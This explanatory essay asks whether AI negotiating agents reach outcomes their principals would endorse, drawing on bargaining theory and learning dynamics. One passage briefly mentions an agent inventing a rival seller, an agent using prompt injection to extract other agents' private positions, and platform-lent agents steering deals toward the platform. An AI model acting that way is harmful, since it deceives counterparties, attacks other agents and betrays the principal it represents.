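# Do negotiations between delegated AI agents converge to outcomes their principals endorse?

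## Bargaining through agents and what counts as endorsement

In automated negotiation, software (the *agent*) makes, accepts or rejects offers for a person or firm (the *principal*). Computer scientists have written negotiating programs since the 1990s. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, made the idea more practical because they can take instructions and haggle in ordinary language. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI negotiators for supplier deals with binding terms, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Consumers may also start using them. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was asking law firms how agents should bargain for their users. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, described the problem as staying loyal to the client without overriding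 the other side's interests.

*The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, gives three reasons to delegate a negotiation: the agent's time costs less than the principal's, the agent may bargain better, or the principal may want to hide who is buying. In each case, the principal ends up with a price she did not negotiate herself. Whether she would endorse that price depends on what it is and on what counts as endorsement.

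### One bicycle, $40 to divide

A seller will accept $60 or more for a used bicycle, and a buyer will pay up to $100. These are their *reservation values*, the worst terms each would accept over no deal. If their agents fail to agree, neither gains anything. If they agree on a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − *p*. The two gains always add up to $40, which is called the *surplus*. At $70, the buyer gets $30 of it and the seller gets $10.

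So any price from $60 to $100 leaves both sides at least as well off as walking away, but knowing this range barely helps predict the price. Economists try to predict it using small games with exact rules. For now, we assume that both agents know both reservation values, although real agents seldom do.

### Three bargaining games

In the *ultimatum game*, one side makes a single offer and the other accepts or rejects it. Suppose the seller's agent asks for $90. If the buyer's agent accepts, the seller gains $30 and the buyer gains $10. If it refuses, the negotiation ends without a deal.

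In the *Nash demand game*, both agents simultaneously claim a share of the $40 surplus, and each gets its claim only if the two claims total no more than $40. If the seller claims $25 and the buyer claims $15, both get their claims and the price is $85. If the buyer claims $20 instead, the claims exceed the surplus by $5 and neither agent gets anything. If the claims total less than $40, nobody gets the remainder. The game goes back to the mathematician John Nash, whose *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950) proposed studying bargaining by modelling the steps of the negotiation itself, alongside a more abstract approach described below.

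The standard tool for working out what sensible agents would do in these games is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. In the demand game, one example is a claim of $25 by the seller's agent and $15 by the buyer's agent. If the seller's agent claims $26 instead, the claims add up to more than $40 and it gets nothing. If it claims $24, it gets $24. The buyer's agent is in the same position. But any two claims that add up to exactly $40 are a Nash equilibrium, including $39 for the seller and $1 for the buyer, which is a price of $99.

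In another, worse equilibrium, both agents claim the full $40 and never trade. Neither can gain by changing its claim alone, because the only claim compatible with the other's is zero.

The ultimatum game has the same problem. Suppose the buyer's agent accepts any price up to $70 and refuses anything higher. The seller's agent then does best by asking for $70, and as long as it does, the buyer's agent gains nothing by changing its policy. The same is true of every other price from $60 to $100.

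An obvious objection is that the threat to refuse $71 is empty, because once the seller's agent asks for $71, the buyer's agent would lose a $29 gain by refusing. For this reason, game theorists often require a *subgame perfect* equilibrium, in which each strategy is a best response from every point of the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. This rules out empty threats, so the seller's agent asks for and gets $100, or $99 if prices are in whole dollars and the buyer's agent turns down deals that gain it nothing. It is debatable how far this refinement should guide us with software, because a program with a hard ceiling of $70 will refuse $71 even though a person who had sworn to refuse it could reconsider.

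The third game, *alternating offers*, is closer to ordinary haggling. The agents take turns to propose a division until one accepts, and waiting costs them something. Ariel Rubinstein analysed it in 1982, and Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, gives a short proof of the result. The cost of waiting enters through a discount factor δ between 0 and 1: a dollar agreed one round later is worth only δ dollars now. Say that whoever is proposing can secure a fraction *x* of the surplus. The responder could refuse, become the proposer in the next round and get *x* then, which is worth δ*x* today. The proposer must therefore leave the responder δ*x* and has no reason to leave more:

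1 − *x* = δ*x*, so *x* = 1/(1 + δ).

With δ = 0.9 and the seller's agent going first, the seller gets about 52.6% of the $40, and the price is $81.05. With δ = 0.99, the price is $80.10. As δ approaches 1, waiting reduces the value of a deal less, so the advantage of moving first shrinks and the split approaches half and half.

Ray also shows that any division is a Nash equilibrium of this game, as in the other two. Only subgame perfection narrows these divisions to one.

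If the two sides differ in patience, a seller who proposes first gets the fraction (1 − δ_b)/(1 − δ_s δ_b), where δ_s is the seller's discount factor and δ_b the buyer's. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an AI agent's binding constraint is computing power, whereas classic bargaining models assume people who are short of time. An agent can start early, run many negotiations at once and keep going, but that doesn't make a buyer who needs the bicycle by Monday any more patient. Even very patient sides split the gains evenly only if they are *equally* patient. With δ_s at 0.99 and δ_b at 0.98, both are very patient by human standards, but the price is still $86.85 because the buyer loses about twice as much from each round of delay.

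### The Nash bargaining solution as a yardstick

To judge whether agents did well for their principals, researchers need a benchmark price. The usual one comes from the abstract approach. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) ignored the order of offers and asked which conditions a reasonable agreement should meet. No other available deal should be better for both sides. If the two positions are symmetrical, the gains should be equal. The agreement should not change if options the parties would not have chosen are removed, or if a person's satisfaction is measured in different units. Nash proved that the only rule meeting all these conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, each measured from the no-deal outcome.

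For the bicycle, the product is (*p* − 60)(100 − *p*). It is 39 at $99, 300 at $90 and 400 at $80, its maximum. The *Nash bargaining solution* is therefore $80, which gives each side a gain of $20.

Alternating offers can lead to the same outcome. *Alternating-Offer Bargaining Games over the Gaussian Interference Channel* (Liu and Erkip, 2010) uses a version in which the reason to avoid delay is the risk that talks collapse after a refusal. If both sides face the same risk, the outcome approaches the Nash solution as that risk shrinks. At a 5% risk per refusal, the seller's agent would get $80.51 if it moved first. Two very different lines of reasoning thus lead to the same price, which is a decent argument for using it as a yardstick.

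The Nash solution is a weak argument for calling $80 the right price. Nash assumed two "highly rational" bargainers of equal skill, each with full knowledge of the other's tastes, and the equal split of money depends on treating each extra dollar as worth the same as the last. If extra dollars matter less and less to the buyer, so that his satisfaction is the square root of his gain, the solution rises to $86.67, and the buyer does worse because of how he values money.

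Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four reasonable conditions also singles out a unique solution, in which each side gets the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. In the plain bicycle example that price is again $80, but with the square-root buyer it is $84.72. If that buyer's agent closes at $85, the buyer does better than under Nash's solution but slightly worse than under Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Neither benchmark reflects what the buyer asked for.

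### Four tests of endorsement

A principal can endorse a deal in at least four senses. A deal is *acceptable* if it leaves her better off than no deal, by her true values. It is *authorised* if it falls within the limits and instructions she gave. It is *efficient* if no other available deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off. It has her *informed approval* if she would approve it knowing how the agents reached it and what other deals were available.

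Suppose an agent agrees to the $99 price without asking the buyer, who had told it to check with him before spending more than $90. The deal is acceptable, since he values the bicycle at $100 and comes out $1 ahead, but it is unauthorised. It is also efficient, because when only the price is open, any change that helps him hurts the seller. He would probably not approve the deal if he learned that the seller would have taken $60 and that his own agent revealed his ceiling in its second message. He might approve if a rival had bid $98, so the test of informed approval has to include what else was obtainable.

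Authorisation is the easiest of the four to check, because checking requires only the instructions and the final terms. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial with real goods, one Claude agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, explaining that its human had allowed it one purchase under $5. According to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), Anthropic has also considered having users sign a document setting out the agent's task and rules, and is weighing how often an agent should check back with its user.

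A signature would establish what the user permitted, but not whether permitting it was right for the user. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish two ways a principal's real preferences get lost: people cannot fully or consistently state what they want, and agents misread what they do state. Suppose the buyer set his $90 limit without knowing that the bicycle needs $20 of repairs, which makes it worth only $80 to him. A purchase at $88 is authorised but leaves him $8 worse off than no deal. Obeying the limit can also lose him a deal he might gladly have taken, for example if the seller will not go below $92 and the buyer's agent never asks him about paying more.

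Efficiency is harder to achieve when agents negotiate over more than price. Suppose the seller can deliver the bicycle at a cost to her of $5, and delivery is worth $15 to the buyer. At $80 with collection, each side gains $20. At $90 with delivery, each gains $25. Two agents that haggled only over price and settled on $80 would miss the better deal, and neither principal would notice from the receipt. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) test for the same problem in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*. Two agents divide 100 units each of two goods, and each agent values one good at 2 per unit and the other at 1, with opposite favourites. Splitting everything equally yields a joint value of 300. Giving each agent all of its favourite yields 400, so the fair-looking split achieves only 75% of the possible value. They also point out that MCP and A2A, the two main technical standards for connecting agents,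 govern how messages travel but don't guarantee that the outcome is efficient or acceptable.

Informed approval is the hardest to measure, because someone has to tell the principal the facts before asking whether he approves. Those facts include how the agents behaved. A buyer may be delighted with $65 until he learns that his agent invented a rival seller to get it. The other side may also have cheated. PYMNTS describes a negotiation contest in which one agent tricked others into revealing their private positions through *prompt injection*, text written so that the receiving model treats it as an instruction. Approval may also depend on who supplied the agent. Shahidi and colleagues call agents that a marketplace lends to its customers "bowling-shoe" agents, and warn that they may steer deals towards the platform's interests or ignore offers elsewhere. A buyer who was happy with $85 may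 change his mind when he finds out that a neighbouring site had the same bicycle for $75.

### Three meanings of "converge"

Convergence may mean that a single negotiation between agents ends in agreement, which researchers measure as an agreement rate. Albayaydh and Zhao, for instance, calculate the share of trials that reach a deal before a limit on turns. The measure is useful but coarse, because deals at $61 and $99 both count as successes. A high rate can even be a bad sign, because some negotiations should end without a deal. That would be the correct outcome here if the buyer valued the bicycle at only $50.

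They may also mean that agents which negotiate repeatedly, adjusting as they go, eventually stop changing what they do. *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (2024) models a player who raises a modest claim if it fitted last time, and keeps it about the same if it clashed with a greedy one. Two such agents might creep towards claims that use up the $40. A timid agent might also end up with a small share for good, and a seller's claim of $39 against a buyer's of $1 is as stable as an even split. Play may also never settle. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, proved that no adjustment rule meeting a few minimal requirements leads to Nash equilibrium in every game.

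In the weakest sense of convergence, only the long-run average settles. Two agents might both claim $30 in every odd round of the demand game and $10 in every even round. Each agent's average claim is then $20, exactly what the Nash solution prescribes. But the odd rounds all end in a clash and the even rounds waste half the surplus, so each principal earns an average of $5 per round when they could have had $20. Several well-known results about learning in games concern averages of this kind. Even a good average payoff matters less to somebody buying one bicycle, who gets a single price, than to a retailer with thousands of supplier contracts, which may reasonably care about little else.

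## Convergence theory for best response, fictitious play and no-regret learning

Imagine that two agents meet every day to split $40. This is the Nash demand game again, except that each agent may demand only $10, $20 or $30. The table shows what one agent gains.

| Own demand | Other demands $10 | Other demands $20 | Other demands $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $20 | $20 | $20 | $0 |
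| $30 | $30 | $0 | $0 |

Three pairs of demands (10–30, 20–20 and 30–10) add up to exactly $40 and are therefore efficient Nash equilibria. Whether the agents reach one of these equilibria depends on the rule each uses to choose its next demand based on past rounds.

### Best response

An agent's *best response* is the action that gives it the highest payoff against the other agent's action. In this game, the best response to a demand of 10 is 30, to 20 is 20, and to 30 is 10. Under the simplest learning rule, each agent assumes that the other will repeat its last demand and plays the best response to it.

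Suppose both agents start by demanding 30. After the clash, each best-responds to 30 by demanding 10, then to 10 by demanding 30, and so on forever. This is the wasteful alternation described earlier, which earns each principal an average of only $5 a round.

The agents never reach an equilibrium unless they start at one. Of the nine possible pairs of demands, the six that are not equilibria all lie on two-round cycles like this one. From 10–20, for example, the agents move to 20–30 and then back to 10–20.

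The agents cycle because both move at once, each reacting to a demand that the other is about to abandon. If just the first agent revised its demand after the clash at 30–30, it would drop to 10, the second would have no reason to leave 30, and both would stop there. Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, describe the same kind of cycle in a simple coordination game and recommend some inertia. If each of our agents tossed a coin to decide whether to keep its last demand, they would have an even chance of escaping the cycle in each round.

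### Fictitious play

*Fictitious play*, which the mathematician George Brown proposed around 1950, uses the whole record instead of the last round. An agent counts how often the other side has made each demand, treats those frequencies as the odds for the next round, and best-responds to them. If the other side has demanded 10 in a fraction *p* of past rounds and 20 in a fraction *q*, the agent expects to gain:

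- 10 from demanding 10,
- 20(*p* + *q*) from demanding 20,
- 30*p* from demanding 30.

If the agents start again from 30–30, neither has seen a 10, so both demand 10 in round 2. Now *p* is 1/2 and a demand of 30 looks worth $15, so both switch to 30 in round 3. That lowers *p* to 1/3, where 10 and 30 both look worth $10 and 20 looks worth only $6.67. If both agents break ties by picking the lower demand, they play 10 in round 4, 30 in rounds 5 and 6, 10 in round 7, and so on, with one 10 in every three rounds.

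These frequencies match a *mixed* Nash equilibrium, in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities. If the other side demands 10 with probability 1/3 and 30 with probability 2/3, then demanding 10 or 30 pays $10 on average and demanding 20 pays less, so neither side gains by changing. Two agents that drew their demands independently with these probabilities would average $10 each per round.

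Our agents earn a third of that. They always make the same demand as each other, so each collects $10 in the one round out of three when both ask for $10 and nothing in the other two, an average of $3.33 per round. Each agent correctly estimates how often the other makes each demand, but doesn't account for the fact that they both ask for $10 in the same rounds.

This still counts as convergence by the usual definition. Wu, Mu and Yang (2024), in *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play Algorithm in Repeated Games*, say that a game has the "fictitious play property" if the frequencies of play approach a Nash equilibrium, whether or not the two sides make compatible demands in the same rounds. A theorem of this kind therefore doesn't give a principal good reason to expect the equilibrium payoff.

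The lockstep breaks easily. If one agent demands 10 once in a round when the other demands 30, perhaps because they break a tie differently, they settle at 10–30 within a few rounds and stay there. If they took turns to update, they would settle there in round 2. *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* shows that rules of this type fail in some coordination games, but that players who gradually forget old rounds and make small random errors do coordinate in the long run. Two copies of the same deterministic program with the same history can't fall out of step by accident, though, so lockstep is a realistic worry if both principals use the same product.

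### Regret and multiplicative weights

The agents earning $3.33 a round could each have earned $10 by demanding 10 every day. *Regret* measures this shortfall. Write *u*(*d*, *e*) for what an agent gains by demanding *d* when the other side demands *e*. If the demands in round *t* were *d*_t and *e*_t, the agent's average regret after *T* rounds is

*R*_T = max over *k* of (1/*T*) Σ *u*(*k*, *e*_t) − (1/*T*) Σ *u*(*d*_t, *e*_t),

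where both sums run over rounds 1 to *T*. The first term is what the best single fixed demand *k* would have earned against the demands the other side actually made. The second is what the agent did earn. In the lockstep pattern regret approaches 10 − 3.33 = $6.67 a round, and more experience doesn't reduce it.

A *no-regret* rule brings average regret to zero or below over time, whatever the other side does. Hart and Mas-Colell credit the first such rule to James Hannan in 1957, and note that fictitious play offers no such guarantee. One of the best-known no-regret rules is *multiplicative weights*. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) lists it among the algorithms typically at the core of software that plays repeatedly for its users, for example in advertising auctions.

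1. Give each demand *k* a weight *w*_k, starting at 1.
2. Choose a demand at random, with probability *w*_k divided by the sum of the three weights.
3. Observe the other side's demand *e*, and multiply every weight by exp(η *u*(*k*, *e*)/30). This includes the weights of demands the agent did not make. The number 30 is the largest possible gain, and η is a learning rate that the designer sets.
4. Go back to step 2.

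With η = 0.69, a weight doubles for every $30 that its demand would have earned. Suppose the other side demands 30 and then 10. Over those two rounds, always demanding 10 or always demanding 20 would have earned $20, and always demanding 30 would have earned $30. The weights are now 1.59, 1.59 and 2, so the agent demands 30 with probability 38.6% and each of the others with probability 30.7%. An agent using best response would have demanded 30 with certainty.

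With three possible demands and a learning rate tuned to the number of rounds, *T*, the agent's expected average regret is at most 30 × √(ln 3 / (2*T*)) dollars, by a standard result. That is $2.22 a round after 100 rounds, 70 cents after 1,000 and 22 cents after 10,000. The bound holds however the other agent behaves, as long as it can't foresee the random draw. A fixed demand of 10 always earns $10, so the agent can expect to average at least $7.78 a round over 100 rounds and $9.30 over 1,000.

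Hart and Mas-Colell give another no-regret rule, which has no learning rate to tune. The agent calculates how much more each fixed demand would have earned than the agent did, ignores any negative differences, and chooses among the remaining demands with probabilities proportional to their differences. After 30–30 and 10–10, our agent has earned a total of $10, while fixed demands of 10, 20 and 30 would have earned $20, $20 and $30. The differences are 10, 10 and 20, so it demands 10 or 20 with probability 1/4 each and 30 with probability 1/2. Two identical agents using this rule can make different demands in round 3, because they now draw at random.

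### What a coarse correlated equilibrium promises

When both agents have vanishing regret, the record of their play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. This is a set of frequencies, one for every pair of demands, under which neither player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action while the other's play stayed the same. The definition is the no-regret condition applied to both players.

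This means that each principal in our game gets at least $10 per round in the long run. Together they get at least $20, which is half the surplus and three times what the agents earned in lockstep. Each principal gets her $10 even if the other agent follows a different rule.

But no-regret learning guarantees only half the surplus. If both agents demand $20 in one round and $30 in the next, and keep alternating, each earns $10 on average. An agent that always demanded $10 would also have earned $10 per round. Always demanding $20 would have earned $20 in every other round, again averaging $10, and always demanding $30 would have earned nothing. The agents can therefore continue this pattern forever with zero regret, even though every second negotiation fails.

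A stricter notion of regret rules out this pattern. It compares what the agent earned with what it would have earned by demanding 10 every time it demanded 30, leaving its other rounds unchanged. Here, the agent would have earned $15 a round instead of $10. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that if all players switch actions with probabilities proportional to this kind of regret, the frequencies of joint play converge to the set of *correlated equilibria*, in which nobody gains from any such replacement. The frequencies may keep drifting within that set.

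Even the stricter notion doesn't guarantee a higher minimum average payoff. If the agents' demands cycle through 10–30, 30–30, 30–10 and 30–30, half the negotiations still fail, and each agent earns $10 once and $30 once every four rounds, again an average of $10 per round. Yet neither agent would have earned more by replacing one demand with another throughout.

Many better outcomes are also coarse correlated equilibria. The agents could settle on 20–20 or alternate between 10–30 and 30–10, and each principal would average $20 either way. They could also stay at 10–30, so that one principal always gets three times as much as the other. No-regret learning is compatible with all of these outcomes, and determining which split it selects requires separate analysis.

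The no-regret guarantee is much more precise in some games. Kolumbus and Nisan study several that have only one coarse correlated equilibrium, so each player's average payoff converges to the same value whichever no-regret algorithms the agents use. Bargaining games are at the other extreme, because a wide range of divisions is stable.

Regret can also understate how much an agent has lost, because it is calculated with the other side's demands held fixed. An opponent who faced a demand for $30 every day might well have learned to ask for $10. An agent can therefore have zero regret after years of accepting $10, even though it could have taught the other side to give it $30. This matters most when one side knows that the other is a learner and tries to exploit that.

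### Games in which averages settle

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved the first major convergence theorem for fictitious play. It covers every finite two-player *zero-sum* game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. The best payoff either player could get against the frequencies of the other's past moves approaches the *value* of the game, which is the average payoff each player can guarantee whatever the other does. The proof works whether the players update simultaneously or in turn, though convergence seemed faster in numerical examples when they took turns.

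Haggling over a price is a zero-sum game only if a deal is certain, because then a dollar more for the seller is a dollar less for the buyer. If incompatible demands can prevent a deal, both sides can lose, and Robinson's theorem, which covers zero-sum games, no longer applies.

Other researchers have extended the result to more classes of games, including, as Wu and colleagues note, games in which one of the two players has only two actions and *potential games*, in which a single shared quantity tracks every player's incentive to change. Wu and colleagues add a class of games with three actions per side, but it excludes games in which an opponent can mix actions so that all three replies are equally good. Our example is excluded because an opponent who demands 10, 20 and 30 with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 does this.

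In our bargaining example the averages converged, though they were misleading, but under fictitious play they don't always converge. Lloyd Shapley showed this in 1964 with a game in which two players each choose 1, 2 or 3. The first player wins a point if the choices match. The second wins a point by being one step ahead, with 1 counting as one step ahead of 3. In equilibrium both choose at random with equal odds. Under fictitious play, the second player moves ahead, the first eventually catches up, and the second moves ahead again. Each stage lasts longer than the one before, since a longer record takes longer to outweigh, so the frequencies of their choices never settle.

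Recent experiments are more encouraging for some markets. In *An empirical study of Fictitious Play for estimating Nash equilibria*, Heymann and Mertikopoulos (2026) ran fictitious play on first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays her bid. They let the bidders' private values be correlated, which most existing methods of calculating an equilibrium cannot handle. In 20 randomly generated auctions and several built by hand, the bidders' strategies, averaged over rounds, came close to equilibrium. In one auction with values between 0 and 1, no bidder could have gained more than about 0.00001 by changing strategy.

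But their success depended on how they handled tied bids. Of the three rules they compared, only the one that gives the item to nobody brought fictitious play close to the theoretical solution, and they admit that this rule is hard to justify in a real auction. They also don't claim that the method works for every first-price auction. The strategies they measured are averages over all past bids.

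### Why no rule works in every game

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, explain why no rule in a large class can always reach a Nash equilibrium. They call a rule *uncoupled* if a player's adjustments depend on her own payoffs and on what everybody does, but not on the other players' payoffs. Negotiating agents normally have to use uncoupled rules because a buyer's agent, for example, doesn't know what the seller would gain from each price.

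In one of their examples, three players in a circle each choose between two actions, and each wants to differ from the next player. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose at random with equal odds. Suppose players 2 and 3 are doing this while player 1 has drifted to 51–49. If player 3's payoffs were slightly different, this position would be the equilibrium, and a rule that converges would have to leave player 1 where she is. Player 1 can't see player 3's payoffs, so she must also stay put in the original game, where she ought to move back. The same argument applies to the other two players. A player's own drift therefore never makes her move back towards equal odds, and it follows mathematically that some small disturbances grow.

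The theorem covers smooth, deterministic, continuous-time rules that depend only on the current strategies. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules still reach equilibrium in some games, including zero-sum games, two-player potential games and several other families. They also point out that uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria, which involve coordination between the players, in every game.

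The impossibility theorem of Milionis and colleagues goes further, because it allows each player's rule to use everybody's payoffs. It requires that the next strategies depend continuously and without randomness on the current ones, and that players who reach a Nash equilibrium stay there. Some measure of distance from equilibrium must also keep falling until the players reach one. The proof shows that no rule can meet all these conditions in a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. The preprint version, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), also rules out guaranteed convergence to approximate equilibria in a family of similar games. In those games, players may never reach a point where nobody could gain more than about 9% of the payoff range by changing strategy.

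The word "impossibility" probably overstates how much this should worry somebody who wants to delegate a negotiation. The rock-paper-scissors variant is *degenerate*, meaning that its payoffs contain exact coincidences that almost all games lack. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, show that convergent rules exist for every non-degenerate game. The simplest picks a Nash equilibrium in advance and moves everyone straight towards it. But they note that a single step of this rule is as hard to compute as the equilibrium itself, and nobody knows how to compute one efficiently in large games. They conjecture that every rule guaranteed to converge has this problem, and prove it for two families of rules.

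Our $40 game is nondegenerate. It has seven isolated Nash equilibria, and a short calculation finds them all. Two agents could therefore converge immediately if someone told both to aim for 20–20. In small bargaining games, the obstacles are that neither agent knows the other's payoffs and that the two principals may not want the same equilibrium. The 2003 result about uncoupled rules is therefore more relevant to negotiation than the results about computation.

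*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) shows that for almost any size of game with three or more players, no simple adaptive rule reaches a pure equilibrium (one without randomising) in every game that has one. If there are enough players relative to the number of actions, however, a simple rule does so in all but a tiny fraction of these games. This is encouraging for large markets, but it does not apply to negotiations between two agents.

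### Averages and actual play

Most of the positive results above concern averages, and actual play can look very different. *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (Talebi, 2013) simulates Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure in matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. The long-run frequencies of play came close to equilibrium, but the frequencies over any 200 consecutive rounds were still unstable.

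Play commonly cycles or behaves chaotically while its averages look excellent, and Milionis and colleagues review work showing that no-regret rules can do this even in zero-sum games. They also report that a broad family of no-regret rules, including multiplicative weights, is unstable around nearly every equilibrium in which players randomise. This could help our agents, because play is then unlikely to settle at the mixed equilibrium that wastes half the surplus, but the result doesn't establish where play goes instead.

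In zero-sum games, the strategies themselves converge under some newer rules, such as *optimistic mirror descent*, which adjusts each step using a guess about the next one. Milionis and colleagues leave open how far their impossibility theorem extends to optimistic rules, because these use information from the last two rounds.

Randomness also helps, because the impossibility theorem covers only deterministic rules. In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) study random rules that are still uncoupled, and look at actual play as well as frequencies. One of their rules converges to approximate equilibria. But convergence can be very slow. Milionis and colleagues remark that even players who jump to random strategies until they hit on a near-equilibrium will eventually find one, but the search takes exponentially long.

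### Principals who bargain once

An obvious objection is that most people don't sell a bicycle 1,000 times. After 100 rounds the regret bound still allows a shortfall of $2.22 a round, and for a single negotiation it is too loose to guarantee anything. Better algorithms won't help much because, as Hart and Mas-Colell point out, no rule can guarantee regret that shrinks faster than 1/√*T*. Someone who bargains once might reasonably prefer an agent that demands 10 and always gets it.

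Although each principal bargains only once, long-run guarantees soon become relevant if one company's agent negotiates for millions of customers and learns from all of them. After 10,000 similar sales, the average shortfall is at most 22 cents per customer.

I find this reply only partly convincing, because the guarantee covers the company's average and not any particular customer.

The company's agent could have no regret even if 5,000 customers got $20 each and another 5,000 lost their deals, as in the alternating pattern of 20–20 and 30–30. Each customer who lost a deal would have been $10 better off with an agent that always demanded $10.

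Learning also causes losses, mostly for early customers. An agent that starts with equal weights demands $30 for a third of its first customers, whatever they would have wanted, and later customers benefit from what it learns when those deals fail. The early customers' instructions may permit this, but it is much less clear that they would approve if they learned that their sale was partly an experiment.

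The reply also assumes that the sales are alike. If one bicycle leaves $40 to divide and the next leaves $400, comparing the agent with the best fixed dollar demand means little. The designer could have the agent learn what *share* to ask for, but then it has to estimate a surplus that it never observes. After a failed negotiation, it may also not find out what the other side would have accepted. Hart and Mas-Colell describe a version of their procedure that needs only the agent's own past actions and payoffs. With that version, the agent doesn't need to know what the other side would have accepted, but it still has to estimate the surplus.

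Finally, the agent has to learn between sales, as multiplicative weights does by updating after every round. A language model with fixed parameters and no record of earlier negotiations does not learn from them, so whether such models have low regret in practice would have to be tested in experiments.

If the same product represents both sides, its developer could skip the learning and program every copy to propose 20–20. The agents would then converge in the first round and waste nothing. But the developer would set the terms of trade for both principals, and would need to know each side's true reservation value to find the middle.

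## Theory of how learning selects a division of the gains

If nobody programs two agents to split $40 evenly, they have to find a split through experience, and many different splits are stable once reached. Economists have studied which splits learners tend to reach since the early 1990s. They mostly had people in mind, but their models are simple rules for adjusting to past payoffs, so the models fit software at least as well.

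### An ultimatum game with two offers

Suppose sellers' agents play the ultimatum game over the $40, each time against a different buyer's agent. Each seller's agent can offer the buyer $20 or $10. Every buyer's agent accepts $20, but some refuse $10.

An offer of $20 always earns the seller $20. An offer of $10 earns her $30 if the buyer's agent accepts and nothing if it refuses. If a fraction *y* of buyers' agents would accept $10, that offer earns her 30*y* dollars on average. The fair offer of $20 therefore earns more when *y* is below 2/3, meaning that more than a third of buyers' agents would refuse $10.

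Subgame perfection predicts the low offer. But making only fair offers is also a Nash equilibrium if more than a third of buyers' agents would refuse $10, because nobody offers $10 and so the agents that would refuse it lose nothing.

Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, asked whether learning would eliminate the refusers. They used the *replicator dynamic*, a rule from biology under which a strategy spreads in proportion to its current share and to how far its payoff exceeds the average. It also describes agents that drop a strategy when its payoff disappoints and copy another agent at random. If *x* is the share of sellers' agents offering $20, the rule gives:

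- rate of change of *x* = *x*(1 − *x*)(20 − 30*y*)
- rate of change of *y* = 10*y*(1 − *y*)(1 − *x*)

The second line is never negative, since accepting $10 is never worse than refusing it. But its size depends on 1 − *x*, the share of low offers. As sellers' agents stop making low offers, buyers' agents stop learning to accept them.

The outcome depends on which side learns first. If half the sellers' agents start out offering a fair $20 and 70% of the buyers' agents start out ready to refuse $10, the equations lead to every seller's agent offering $20, with about half the buyers' agents still ready to refuse $10. If only 50% of the buyers' agents are ready to refuse at the start, the share of fair offers rises from 50% to 59%, but by then only a third of the buyers' agents would refuse $10. Fair offers then decline until every seller's agent offers $10.

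### Why responders make more mistakes

In practice, some agents will always try a low offer, by accident or as an experiment, and each such offer teaches buyers' agents to accept. Gale and colleagues therefore added noise: in each population, a small fraction of agents mislearn and adopt a random strategy. Noise among sellers' agents keeps producing low offers, which gradually reduce the number of buyers' agents that refuse them, while noise among buyers' agents keeps adding new refusers. If the buyers' side is more than about 5.8 times as noisy as the sellers', fair offers can last indefinitely, however small both amounts of noise are. In that steady state, between 41% and 50% of buyers' agents would refuse $10.

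Gale and colleagues expect this kind of imbalance because agents with limited attention make more errors when those errors lose them little money. When nearly every offer is $20, a buyer's agent that would respond wrongly to a $10 offer loses almost nothing, because it rarely receives one, whereas a seller's agent that makes the wrong offer loses a substantial amount.

They also simulated the full game with 40 units to divide and any whole-number offer from 1 to 40. For the bicycle, subgame perfection would give the buyer $1. When strategies were evenly spread at the start and noise shrank as the stakes rose, the buyer's share settled at $9, a price of $91, in all 16 settings they tried. It settled at $7 when both sides were equally noisy throughout, and it settled at $2 or $3 when sellers' agents were ten times as noisy.

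Gale and colleagues caution against putting weight on the exact offer of 9, because it changes with the kind of mistakes agents make. The offer is surprisingly hard to raise, though, and barely changed even when up to 95% of the agents that misread the game fell back on an even split.

The result also requires buyers' agents to respond slowly to small gains. If they all used best response, the first few low offers would turn every refuser into an accepter, and the fair equilibrium would collapse. Each buyer, considered alone, wants an agent that accepts $10 when the alternative is nothing, but if all buyers have such agents, sellers' agents will offer $10.

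### Reinforcement and the medium term

*Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (Roth and Erev, 1995) uses a rule that needs even less information. An agent gives each strategy a number, its *propensity*, and picks strategies with probabilities proportional to their propensities. After each round, it adds its payoff to the propensity of the strategy it used. Say a seller's agent can offer $10 or $20 and starts with a propensity of 20 for each. If it offers $10 and the other side refuses, its payoff is zero and the propensities stay the same. If it then offers $20 and earns $20, that offer's propensity rises to 40, so it will offer $20 next time with probability 2/3. Later payoffs change the probabilities less because the sum of the propensities keeps growing.

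They compared this rule with experiments in which people played three games for ten rounds, with new opponents each time. The first was the ultimatum game. In the second, several buyers, usually nine, bid for one object. In the third, two people contributed to a shared good and only the larger contribution counted. In the subgame perfect equilibrium of each game, one side gets almost everything. People moved quickly towards that outcome in the last two games but not in the ultimatum game.

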